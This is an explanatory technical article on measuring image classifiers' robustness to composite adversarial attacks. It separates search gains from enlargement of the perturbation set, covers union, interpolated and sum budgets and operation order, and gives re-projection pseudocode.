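# Stronger attack or larger threat model: measuring robustness to composite adversarial attacks

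## What robust accuracy measures and how a composite attack can lower it

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine learning model answer wrongly. Most research concerns image classifiers (models that assign each picture to one class from a fixed list) because a change too faint for a person to notice is often enough to turn a right answer into a wrong one. An adversarial attack is a procedure that looks for such changes. Researchers run attacks on their own and each other's models and report the share of test images that each model still classifies correctly.

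A composite adversarial attack applies two or more operations to the same image, such as a rotation, then a colour shift, then faint noise. It often lowers a model's measured robust accuracy more than any of those operations does alone. This may be because it finds errors that earlier attacks missed among the same permitted changes, in which case the earlier figure was too high. It may also be because the composite attack permits more changes, in which case the earlier figure may have been correct.

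### Perturbation sets and norms

An attacker who could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog would defeat any classifier, so an evaluation has to state which changes count. The perturbation set $S(x)$ contains every altered version of the input $x$ that the evaluation allows. A common recipe, which *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) sets out in general form, is to choose a distance $d$ and a threshold $\varepsilon$:

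$$S(x) = \{x' : d(x, x') \le \varepsilon\}$$

The threshold is called the budget. For a rotation, it is an angle, such as 10 degrees. For changes to pixel values, it is usually a limit on a norm of the difference between the original and altered images.

Suppose a grey image has four pixels with brightness values (100, 120, 200, 40) on a scale from 0 to 255, and an altered version has values (103, 120, 196, 40). The difference is (3, 0, −4, 0). Its $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, which is 4. Its $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length, $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. Its $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 7.

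Under these norms, the set of perturbations allowed by an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4 neither contains nor is contained in the set allowed by an $\ell_2$ budget of 5. Moving all four pixels by 4 at once stays within the $\ell_\infty$ budget but gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 8, which exceeds the $\ell_2$ budget. Moving a single pixel by 5 stays within the $\ell_2$ budget but exceeds the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

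The usual $\ell_\infty$ budget for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255, or 8 brightness levels out of 255. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that researchers choose such budgets so that every perturbation within the budget leaves the picture's true class unchanged.

### Robust accuracy, and why an attack can only overstate it

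A model $f$ is robust on an image $x$ with true class $y$ if it answers $y$ for every member of $S(x)$. Robust accuracy is the expected share of images for which this holds:

$$\mathrm{RA}(f, S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = y\}\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an image counts as wrong if the model gives a wrong answer anywhere in $S(x)$. In practice, the expectation becomes an average over a test set, such as the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10.

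Nobody can check every member of the set. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8 levels lets each of them take up to 17 values, so the number of allowed versions has nearly 3,800 digits. Cleverer methods run into trouble too: for norm-bounded sets the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, Croce and colleagues note, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Evaluators therefore run an attack $A$, which searches $S(x)$ and returns one member $A(x)$. They then count how often the model is right on what came back. This is the measured robust accuracy, in the form that Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write it:

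$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(A(x_i)) = y_i\}$$

For each image, the value at $A(x_i)$ is at least as large as the minimum over $S(x_i)$. Averaging preserves the inequality, so the measured figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy on the same test images. This argument requires $A(x_i)$ to lie inside $S(x_i)$, a condition that a composite attack can easily break. A successful attack proves that the model fails on the altered image, since anyone can feed that image to the model and check, but an unsuccessful attack may only mean that the search was poor. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives the same caveat about its own results, because stronger attacks may still be found.

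A stronger attack can greatly lower measured robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) re-tested several defences with a search method that does not use the model's gradients. The robust accuracy of PixelDefend, a 2017 defence for CIFAR-10, fell from 75% to under 10% at the same perturbation budget. That of another defence, on ImageNet, fell from 75% to 0%.

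Reasoning alone can sometimes show that a reported robust accuracy is too high. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.7, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The model gives that grey image one answer, which is right only for the test images of one class.

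A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a certificate, a mathematical proof that no member of $S(x)$ changes the answer. Certified bounds are often far below the true value, but sometimes they nearly meet the upper bound found by attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a handwritten-digit model with a verified lower bound of 93.32%. Their attacks lowered its measured robust accuracy from 96.38% to 93.96%, so the true value on that test set is between 93.32% and 93.96%.

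### What happens when the set grows

Suppose a second perturbation set $S^+(x)$ strictly contains $S(x)$ for every $x$. The minimum over a set cannot exceed the minimum over any of its subsets, so $\mathrm{RA}(f, S^+) \le \mathrm{RA}(f, S)$. Enlarging the set therefore lowers robust accuracy or leaves it unchanged. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against the budget, and by the same argument the true curve never rises as the budget grows.

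The inequality applies only when one set of allowed perturbations contains the other, so it doesn't order, for example, the two norm budgets in the four-pixel example. It also doesn't cover measured robust accuracy, which can rise when the set grows because an attack may search the larger set poorly and break fewer images. An evaluator can prevent this by counting every image broken by either the old attack or the new one.

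Measured robust accuracy can fall in two ways, corresponding to the two inequalities. A search gain is the drop from finding more failures inside an unchanged perturbation set, while an enlargement effect is the drop from allowing inputs that the earlier set excluded. An example with ten images shows both, with attack A searching $S$ and attack C searching the larger set $S^+$.

| Images | Wrong answer exists in $S$ | Wrong answer exists in $S^+$ | Attack A | Attack C |
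|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | yes | yes | breaks them | breaks them |
| 4–5 | yes | yes | misses them | breaks them, with versions inside $S$ |
| 6–7 | no | yes | cannot break them | breaks them |
| 8 | no | yes | cannot break it | misses it |
| 9–10 | no | no | cannot break them | cannot break them |

Measured robust accuracy is 70% under attack A and 30% under attack C. Of the 40-point difference, 20 points are search gain, because $S$ already contained failures for images 4 and 5 that attack A missed. The robust accuracy over $S$ was therefore 50%. The other 20 points, from images 6 and 7, are an enlargement effect and do not change the robust accuracy over $S$. This split cannot be recovered from the two measured figures alone. If attack C had broken images 4 and 5 with versions outside $S$, even its full output would not be enough to establish that $S$ also contained failures for them.

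### Projected gradient descent, adversarial training and AutoAttack

Most attacks on images climb a loss function, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises it fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of full budget size in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, usually from a random starting point, and after each one moves the image back to the nearest member of $S(x)$ if it has strayed outside:

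$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $L$ the loss, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\Pi$ the projection back into the set. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network with increasing effort at a fixed budget of 8 brightness levels. Accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The set stayed the same, so the whole drop of about ten points is search gain.

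That network had itself been through adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly generates new attacks on the training images, typically with PGD, and updates the model to classify the altered images correctly. Formally, the developer looks for parameters that minimise the worst loss inside $S(x)$, averaged over the training images. The choice of $S(x)$ matters a great deal because resistance to small pixel changes does not guarantee resistance to rotation or a shift of hue.

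Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and requires no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximize different losses. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. On 49 published models with no random component, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and by more than ten points in 13 cases. For a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues, it lowered the figure from 47.04% to 44.04%. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim that it finds every adversarial example.

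### Single attacks, ensembles and composites

AutoAttack is an attack ensemble, meaning that each member attack starts from the original image and the evaluator keeps the worst result. An ensemble can produce only a search gain if all its members stay inside the same $S(x)$. If each member has its own set, the ensemble searches the union of those sets, which *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) treats as a separate threat model.

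A composite attack instead passes the output of one operation to the next, as in $A_2(A_1(x))$. Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) calls such a chain an ensemble of attacks "in a serial connection". Two rather different methods share the name "composite adversarial attack" and the abbreviation CAA.

The older CAA, introduced in *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), automatically searches for a good sequence of existing attacks, where each attack gives the next a better starting point. In the paper's $\ell_\infty$ experiments, the accumulated change must stay within one budget. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, AutoAttack left 49.25% accuracy and the CAA sequence left 49.18%, a difference of seven images in 10,000, but the sequence needed only 800 gradient computations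 against AutoAttack's 4,850. The gap was larger on ImageNet, where AutoAttack left 40.03% and CAA left 38.30%. These gains come from better search, but not from composition alone, because CAA also keeps the intermediate result of every stage, as an ensemble would.

The unrestricted experiments by Mao and colleagues have no common budget. On a benchmark of bird and bicycle photographs, two defences scored close to 100% against image corruptions, spatial changes and a noise attack separately, but around zero against composed attacks. Their printed example for this setting applies fog twice and then adds noise, and the resulting image may lie outside every set that the separate attacks searched. The near-perfect and near-zero scores can therefore both be correct. The same doubt applies to an example in their introduction, where a spatial attack followed by FGSM has a 26% higher error rate than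 an ensemble of the two, because they give no bound common to both procedures.

The other CAA comes from *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), whose attack chains changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation with small pixel changes. Each operation has its own permitted interval, and the attack optimises both the size of each change and the order of the operations. Each added operation makes new images reachable. Hsiung and colleagues write that earlier combined attacks "expanded the perturbation space" and raised the error rate, but this description does not separate the effect of the larger space from any gain from better search.

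### What else a threat model fixes

Robust accuracy depends only on the model, the images and $S(x)$. A threat model states all of an attacker's limits, so it also covers what the attacker knows and how much work they can do. In a white-box evaluation, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. Black-box attackers know less. Some see the output probabilities, some see only the predicted class, and some must develop their attacks on a substitute model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise assuming that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, following the old principle that a method's security should not depend on keeping the method secret.

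An attacker's work can be limited by capping computation or the number of attempts, such as queries to the model. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that stronger attacks tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy but take more computation. Dong and colleagues plot accuracy once against the perturbation budget and once against the number of iterations or queries, and they found that the ranking of two defences can change as any of these increases. A defence whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 iterations has the same robust accuracy as one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10, although it is harder to break.

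Suppose a developer claims robustness only against attackers limited to 1,000 queries. An attack that stays inside $S(x)$ but uses 100,000 queries can show that robust accuracy over $S(x)$ is lower than previously measured, but this search gain does not refute the developer's claim.

Carlini and colleagues also hold that an attack must stay within the defence's stated perturbation set to count as a break. If a defence promises robustness to $\ell_2$ changes of norm up to 1.5, an attack that exceeds that limit may well be useful research, but it "is not a break of the defense". A search gain under the stated limits corrects the earlier figure, as it did for PixelDefend, whose robust accuracy was never 75%. An enlargement effect shows how the model fares when the attacker may do more, so the earlier figure remains the best available estimate of robust accuracy under the original limits.

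## Working out which inputs a composite attack can reach

To tell whether a composite attack stays inside an earlier perturbation set, the evaluator has to work out every image the chain of operations could produce, not just those from one run.

### Writing down the reachable set

The first step is to list the operations in the order in which the attack applies them, each with its budget. Write $T_i(x;\theta_i)$ for the $i$-th operation, where $\theta_i$ stands for its settings and $\Theta_i$ for the range of settings that the budget allows. For a rotation, $\theta_i$ is an angle, and $\Theta_i$ might run from −10 to 10 degrees. For pixel noise, $\theta_i$ is a whole array of changes, and $\Theta_i$ might contain every array in which no change exceeds 8/255. A chain of $n$ operations can then reach

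$$S(x)=\{\,T_n(\cdots T_2(T_1(x;\theta_1);\theta_2)\cdots;\theta_n)\;:\;\theta_i\in\Theta_i \text{ for every } i\,\}$$

In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) treat each operation as a map from one set of images to another. The second operation acts on every image the first can produce, the third on every image the first two can produce together, and so on.

Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*, write out such a set for a rotation and shift followed by $\ell_\infty$ noise:

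$$S(x)=\{\,T(x;\theta,u,v)+\delta\;:\;|\theta|\le 30^\circ,\ |u|\le 3,\ |v|\le 3,\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\,\}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical shifts in pixels. The noise budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much the final image can differ from the rotated image. The final image differs much more from the original, because rotation moves edges and so changes many pixel values greatly. Rowe and colleagues rotated, shifted and rescaled every image in the CIFAR-10 test set, and none of the results stayed within the norm budgets. A norm budget on the last step of a chain is therefore a poor guide to how far the final image is from the original.

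The reachable set also depends on whether each operation can leave the input unchanged. If zero rotation and zero noise are both allowed, the chain can reach everything that either operation reaches alone. If an operation has a minimum strength, such as a fog effect that always adds some fog, the chain may miss images that the other operations reach without it. An operation that appears twice in the chain, like the fog in the example from Mao and colleagues, needs two entries in the list because it can use its full budget each time.

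The evaluator should also check whether the code enforces each limit or only penalises breaking it. Laidlaw and Feizi's attack, ReColorAdv, replaces each colour in a picture with another, using the same mapping throughout. The code caps each colour change at a fixed size, so that limit is a true budget. A second rule, that similar colours should change in similar ways, is only a penalty in the loss, so the optimiser can break it if the gain elsewhere in the loss is large enough.

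*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Its method relights a portrait and then adds noise of at most 0.02 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, to stop face-swapping software from copying the person's identity. Seven lighting coefficients each have a preferred interval, but the method only penalizes values outside it, so a reachable set that uses those intervals as budgets would be too small. An evaluator who wants to use them as budgets has to discard every output whose coefficients fall outside them.

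### Union, interpolated and sum sets

For two kinds of change that both add something to the pixel values, such as $\ell_\infty$ noise and $\ell_1$ noise, there are three natural ways to combine the budgets. Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of differences from the original image that each budget allows. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{union set:}\quad & A\cup B\\
\text{interpolated set:}\quad & \{\beta a+(1-\beta)b \;:\; a\in A,\ b\in B,\ 0\le\beta\le 1\}\\
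\text{sum set:}\quad & \{a+b \;:\; a\in A,\ b\in B\}
\end{aligned}$$

In the union set, the attacker picks one kind of change for each image and may use the full budget for that change. In the interpolated set, the attacker may mix the two kinds, but the budget shares must add up to one, for example 30% of the first budget and 70% of the second. In the sum set, the attacker may use both budgets in full. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) introduced attacks on the interpolated set in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* and called them affine attacks, a name that later papers kept.

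For norm balls (the sets of all differences whose norm is at most some budget), each of these sets contains the one before. The interpolated set contains the union because setting $\beta=1$ gives all of $A$ and $\beta=0$ gives all of $B$. Scaling a difference down keeps it in its norm ball, so $\beta a$ is in $A$ and $(1-\beta)b$ is in $B$. Their sum is therefore in the sum set, which means the sum set contains the interpolated set.

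The interpolated set is also the convex hull of the union, meaning the smallest set that contains the union and the line segment between any two of its own points. Every interpolated point $\beta a+(1-\beta)b$ is in the hull because it lies on the segment between $a$ and $b$. Conversely, every point in the hull is a weighted average of points from $A$ and $B$. If the points from $A$ have total weight $\beta$, this average equals $\beta a+(1-\beta)b$, where $a$ is the weighted average of the points from $A$ and $b$ is that of the points from $B$. A norm ball contains all weighted averages of its points, so $a$ is in $A$ and $b$ is in $B$.

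Every member of the sum set is twice some member of the interpolated set, because $a+b=2\left(\tfrac12 a+\tfrac12 b\right)$, so the sum set cannot be arbitrarily larger than the interpolated set.

The convex-hull argument fails for budgets that limit only how many pixels may change ($\ell_0$ budgets). *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) points out that an $\ell_0$ ball is not convex, unlike the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ balls. If an attacker may change one pixel, averaging a change to the first pixel with a change to the second alters two pixels, which exceeds the budget. Under an $\ell_0$ budget, the interpolated set can therefore be smaller than the convex hull of the union, and the evaluator has to work out the interpolated set directly.

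### A linear classifier with exact attacks

A small example shows how much the choice of set can matter even when the searches work correctly. Suppose a classifier computes $h(x)=2x_1+x_2+x_3+b$ and predicts class 1 when the result is positive. For an input of class 1, call $h(x)$ the margin; an attack succeeds if it pushes the margin below zero. Let the $\ell_\infty$ budget be 0.1 and the $\ell_1$ budget 0.25.

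The best $\ell_\infty$ attack lowers all three values by 0.1, which reduces the margin by $0.1\times(2+1+1)=0.4$. The best $\ell_1$ attack uses its whole budget on the value with the largest weight, which reduces the margin by $0.25\times 2=0.5$. A mixture with share $\beta$ of $\ell_\infty$ noise and $1-\beta$ of $\ell_1$ noise reduces it by at most $0.4\beta+0.5(1-\beta)$, which never exceeds 0.5. Using both budgets in full reduces it by $0.4+0.5=0.9$.

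| Set | A worst change to $(x_1,x_2,x_3)$ | Loss of margin |
|---|---|---|
| Union | (−0.25, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| Interpolated | (−0.25, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| Sum | (−0.35, −0.1, −0.1) | 0.9 |

The interpolated set contains inputs that the union lacks. Adding half of each attack gives the change (−0.175, −0.05, −0.05), whose $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.175 and $\ell_1$ norm of 0.275 each exceed their budget. But this change reduces the margin by only 0.45, so allowing it doesn't make this classifier less robust.

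An input with margin 0.7 withstands every change in the union and interpolated sets, but the worst change in the sum set lowers its margin to −0.2. All the attacks here are exact, so better search cannot explain the difference. An evaluator who ran the two attacks separately and then saw their sum succeed would be wrong to conclude that the separate attacks were weak.

### Norm budgets on real images

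Chaining two attacks with the same norm is the simplest way to enlarge a set by accident. If both have an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the union and interpolated sets are still the ordinary ball of radius 8/255, but the sum set is the ball of radius 16/255. The first attack can raise a pixel's brightness from 100 to 108, and the second can raise it to 116 if it measures its budget from the image it receives. With five such attacks, the pixel could reach 140. Re-projection, which moves the image back inside the overall budget, prevents this.

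Chaining different norms is harder to judge by eye. If noise changes all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the $\ell_2$ length of the change is

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\tfrac{8}{255}\approx 1.74$$

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, give 0.5 as the usual $\ell_2$ budget for this dataset, so the $\ell_\infty$ noise alone can be more than three times as long as an $\ell_2$ evaluation would allow. Adding an $\ell_2$ attack with its full budget of 0.5 raises the maximum length to 2.24, which the attacker reaches by pushing every value about 2.3 brightness levels further in the same direction.

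The attacker could instead use the whole $\ell_2$ budget on a single colour value. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 is 127.5 brightness levels, so with the 8 levels from the $\ell_\infty$ noise the value could move by up to 135.5 levels. The phrase "an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5" could describe the union, the interpolated set or the sum, and the sum contains images far outside both budgets.

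### Why linear classifiers lose nothing to interpolation

In the three-value example, the interpolated set did no more damage than the union. The same holds for every linear classifier. Tramèr and Boneh prove, as Claim 3 of their paper, that a linear classifier has the same error rate on the interpolated set as on the union of two norm balls. A change $r$ affects such a classifier's output only through the weighted total $w\cdot r$. For a mixed change,

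$$w\cdot(\beta a+(1-\beta)b)=\beta\,(w\cdot a)+(1-\beta)\,(w\cdot b)$$

which is a weighted average of what $a$ and $b$ achieve separately. An average can't be more extreme than both of its parts, so one of the pure attacks always does at least as much damage. The proof also covers a non-linear model that behaves linearly within both norm balls around each input.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, explain the same fact geometrically. A linear classifier divides the input space into two halves along a flat surface. If the $\ell_1$ ball and the $\ell_\infty$ ball both lie in the same half, so does every line segment between them, and therefore their whole convex hull.

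This protects a linear classifier against attacks outside both budgets. With budgets of 12 for $\ell_1$ and 8/255 for $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10, the largest $\ell_2$ ball that fits inside the union has a radius of 0.22, by Croce and Hein's formula. The largest that fits inside the convex hull has a radius of just over 0.6. A linear classifier that withstands both attacks must therefore also withstand every $\ell_2$ attack with the usual budget of 0.5, although many of those attacks lie outside the union. For the sum set, the radius is about 1.23, which is twice the geometric mean of the two budgets.

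Deep networks are not linear, so whether this carries over to them has to be tested. Croce and Hein (2021) took a CIFAR-10 network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks and trained it for three more passes over the data, using only $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Its accuracy under $\ell_2$ attacks of size 0.5 rose from 59.8% to 68.1%. Four methods that also trained on $\ell_2$ attacks reached between 67.0% and 68.4%, so leaving $\ell_2$ attacks out of training barely reduced accuracy under them.

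A second experiment varied the two training budgets while keeping their product fixed. The convex-hull formula predicts roughly the same $\ell_2$ robustness for every pair of budgets, while the union formula predicts guaranteed radii from 0.13 to 0.44. The measured $\ell_2$ robustness curves were similar for all the pairs, which favours the convex-hull formula. The evidence is indirect, since starting every version from the same network and training it only briefly could also make the curves similar.

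Tramèr and Boneh also show that the result can fail badly for a non-linear model. They construct a two-class problem in which one feature indicates the class with about 98% reliability and at least 200 others each weakly indicate it. An attacker with only the $\ell_\infty$ budget can reverse all the weak features but barely change the strong one, while an attacker with only the $\ell_1$ budget can reverse the strong feature but barely change the weak ones. A suitable non-linear classifier keeps at least 65% accuracy against the union of the two attacks.

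An attacker who uses two thirds of the $\ell_\infty$ budget and one third of the $\ell_1$ budget has just enough to set the strong feature to zero and remove the hint from each weak feature. The altered input then carries no information about its class, so no classifier can do better than 50%. A good score on the union set therefore does not guarantee a good score on the interpolated set, even when both budgets are norms.

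### Rotations, brightness and other changes that are not additions

Half of a 30-degree rotation usually means a 15-degree rotation, but it could also mean the pixel-by-pixel average of the original and rotated pictures. Tramèr and Boneh use the first meaning, so a share $\beta$ of a rotation budget means a smaller range of angles. The interpolated set still contains the union and lies inside the set that uses both budgets in full, but it is no longer the convex hull of the union. The averaging argument behind Claim 3 no longer applies, because a 15-degree rotation does not necessarily do half as much damage as a 30-degree one.

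Their Theorem 4 formalizes this by proving that mixing rotations with noise can fool even a linear classifier on more inputs than the union of the two attacks can. They model an image as a grid in which one feature is strongly related to the class and the others are weakly related. A rotation or translation with budget $N$ can swap the strong feature with the feature at any of $N$ positions, including its own. Translations of up to three pixels in each direction give $N=49$. The classifier gives the strong feature the largest weight, and all weights are positive.

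The proof constructs an input for which the most harmful swap is very short. Let one unit be the most margin that full-budget $\ell_\infty$ noise can remove. The input has a margin of 1.1 units and the worst swap removes 1 unit, so neither attack succeeds alone. But the swap uses only 2 of the 49 positions, which leaves the attacker 47/49, or 96%, of the noise budget. The mixture removes 1.96 units, and the input is misclassified. Against a linear classifier, half of a norm budget causes half of the damage, but a small share of a rotation budget may cause all the damage that the full budget could.

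Laidlaw and Feizi prove a related result for brightness. Their combined attack multiplies every pixel of a grey image by one common factor and then adds $\ell_\infty$ noise. Each step has its full budget, so the set of reachable images is the counterpart of a sum set. Suppose an image has two pixels with values 0.50 and 0.80, the factor may lie between 0.9 and 1.1, and the noise may change each pixel by up to 0.03. Brightening by 10% gives 0.55 and 0.88, and noise can then produce 0.58 and 0.85. Noise alone could not do this, because the pixels change by 0.08 and 0.05. Brightening alone could not do it either, because the two pixels would need different factors. They prove that some images can always be reached by the combination but by neither change alone if the brightness budget exceeds the noise budget and at least one pixel is bright enough. Lyu and colleagues give a similar proof for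 relighting followed by noise.

These proofs show that the combined set is larger. They don't show that any particular neural network makes more mistakes on it.

### Measured accuracy on the three sets

Tramèr and Boneh tested this on networks that they had adversarially trained against both kinds of change, using the more harmful of the two for each training image. The attacks could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels. The $\ell_\infty$ budget was 0.3 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 4/255 on CIFAR-10. The $\ell_1$ budget on CIFAR-10 was 2000/255.

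To mix $\ell_\infty$ noise with rotation and translation, their attack drew random rotations and shifts within a share $\beta$ of the rotation and translation budget. It then ran an $\ell_\infty$ attack on each resulting image with the remaining share, $1-\beta$, of the noise budget and kept the most harmful result. To mix $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ noise, it updated the two perturbations in turn. Each accuracy comes from 1,000 test images.

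| Dataset | Kinds of change | Accuracy on the union set | Accuracy on the interpolated set | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$ and rotation-translation | 83.8% | 62.6% | 21.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ and rotation-translation | 65.7% | 56.0% | 9.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ | 61.1% | 58.0% | 3.1 |

The large falls in the first two rows agree with Theorem 4. Weak attacks on the union set are an unlikely explanation, because the separate rotation-translation attack tried every combination on a grid and the $\ell_\infty$ attack took 100 steps from each of 20 or more starting points. Most of the fall is therefore probably an enlargement effect, though the experiment did not measure the two effects separately. The mixed attack only sampled rotations at random, so the true accuracy on the interpolated set may be even lower.

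Tramèr and Boneh conclude from the last row that mixtures of norm-bounded noise are "no stronger than their union", as Claim 3 predicts for a model that is nearly linear around each image. But the measured accuracy fell by 31 images in 1,000. The network may be slightly non-linear within the budgets, or the alternating attack may have found failures in the union set that the separate attacks missed. Either way, the drop is small compared with those for rotation and translation.

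Rowe and colleagues argue that interpolation "unreasonably constrains" the attacker by splitting one budget between the two attacks, since people cannot tell a rotated image with faint noise from the same rotated image without it. Their attack therefore uses both budgets in full. It tries 300 combinations of angle and shift, keeps the most harmful one, and then runs a strong $\ell_\infty$ attack on the resulting image.

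For models trained on the union set, accuracy fell from 91.25% on the union to 44.52% on the full composition on MNIST, and from 49.86% to 14.25% on CIFAR-10. These falls are much larger than those Tramèr and Boneh found, but the two studies also used different training methods, and the $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10 was about twice as large, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from using full budgets. The accuracies on the full composition may also be too high, because the rotation that does the most harm alone may not do the most harm when noise is added afterwards.

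Rowe and colleagues also prove that no linear classifier can exceed 50% accuracy against a full-budget composition in a simplified setting like the one in Theorem 4. We can infer little from this about the gap between composition and union, because Tramèr and Boneh had already shown, for a very similar setting and the same noise budget, that the union alone pushes every classifier close to 50% accuracy when the number of reachable positions is large.

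The choice between the two sets depends on which images an attacker should be allowed to use, and no experiment can settle that. Interpolation keeps the total change comparable to a single full-budget change, which helps test whether mixing changes is harmful in itself. Full budgets better model an attacker who has no reason to reduce one change in order to use another.

### Why the order belongs to the set

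Unlike many other operations, additions of noise commute. Adding $\ell_1$ noise and then $\ell_\infty$ noise can produce the same images as adding them in the reverse order, so the order can affect how well the search works but not which images it can reach.

Suppose an attack can multiply a pixel's brightness by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1 and add noise of up to 8 levels in either direction. If the pixel starts at 100 and the attack scales first, the result can range from $90-8=82$ to $110+8=118$. If the attack adds noise first, the scaling also acts on the noise, and the result can range from $0.9\times 92=82.8$ to $1.1\times 108=118.8$. Neither range contains the other, so robust accuracy under one order doesn't bound robust accuracy under the other.

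When an attack combines rotation with $\ell_\infty$ noise, testing rotation followed by noise can cover both orders. Rowe and colleagues rotate images by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of neighbouring old ones. If the attack adds the noise first, the rotation averages it, and an average of changes that are each at most $\varepsilon$ is itself at most $\varepsilon$. Adding noise after the rotation can therefore produce the same image. Testing only noise followed by rotation would miss some images, because rotation leaves black corners where the picture no longer fills the frame, and only noise added afterwards can brighten them.

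*CARBEN* (2022), an online demonstration of composite attacks, lets users rearrange the operations and see how the image and the model's answer change. The attack by Hsiung and colleagues can run with a fixed order, a random order, or one that it learns for each image. If the attacker may choose the order, the perturbation set is the union over all the permitted orders:

$$S_{\text{free}}(x)=\bigcup_{\pi} S_\pi(x)$$

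where $S_\pi(x)$ is the set that the chain can reach in order $\pi$. Two operations have 2 orders and six have 720. A random order calls for the same union, since any of the orders might come up, although a single run tries only some of them.

When the attacker can choose the order of the perturbations, a model is robust on an image only if it is robust under every fixed order. Its robust accuracy is therefore no higher than its lowest robust accuracy under any fixed order, and it can be lower still because different images may fail under different orders. Suppose a developer claimed robustness to "rotate, then change the hue, then add noise". An attack that succeeds only by changing the hue first has enlarged the set of reachable inputs, even if the limits on angle, hue shift and noise are unchanged.

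## Keeping a composite attack inside a stated norm bound

To test an existing robustness figure, an evaluator has to keep the total change made by the whole chain of attacks within the norm ball used for that figure. Limiting each attack separately isn't enough, because their combined changes can exceed the bound.

### Re-projection after each operation

Mao and colleagues place a re-projection module between consecutive attacks in a sequence. The module measures the accumulated change from the original image and, if it exceeds the overall budget, clips or rescales it to fit. Their search would otherwise favour sequences that go far out of bounds. The best five-attack sequence the search found for CIFAR-10 has $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 8, 8, 6, 2 and 1 brightness levels, which add up to 25, while the overall budget is 8.

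The version below also runs the module after the last attack, since that attack can exceed the norm bound as easily as the others. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

```
input: original image x, true class y, model f,
       attacks A_1 ... A_n, overall budget eps

z = x
for i = 1 ... n:
    z = A_i(z)                 # start from the previous result
    d = z - x                  # total change from the ORIGINAL
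    if norm(d) > eps:
        d = project(d, eps)    # clip for l_inf, rescale for l_2
    z = clip(x + d, 0, 1)      # keep valid pixel values
    if f(z) != y:
        return z               # success, tested after projection
return "no success"
```

Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 and the overall budget is 8 levels. The first attack raises the pixel to 106, which is within the budget, so the module does not change it. The second attack also has a budget of 8, but measured from the image it receives, and it raises the pixel to 113. The total change from the original is now 13, so the module moves the pixel back to 108.

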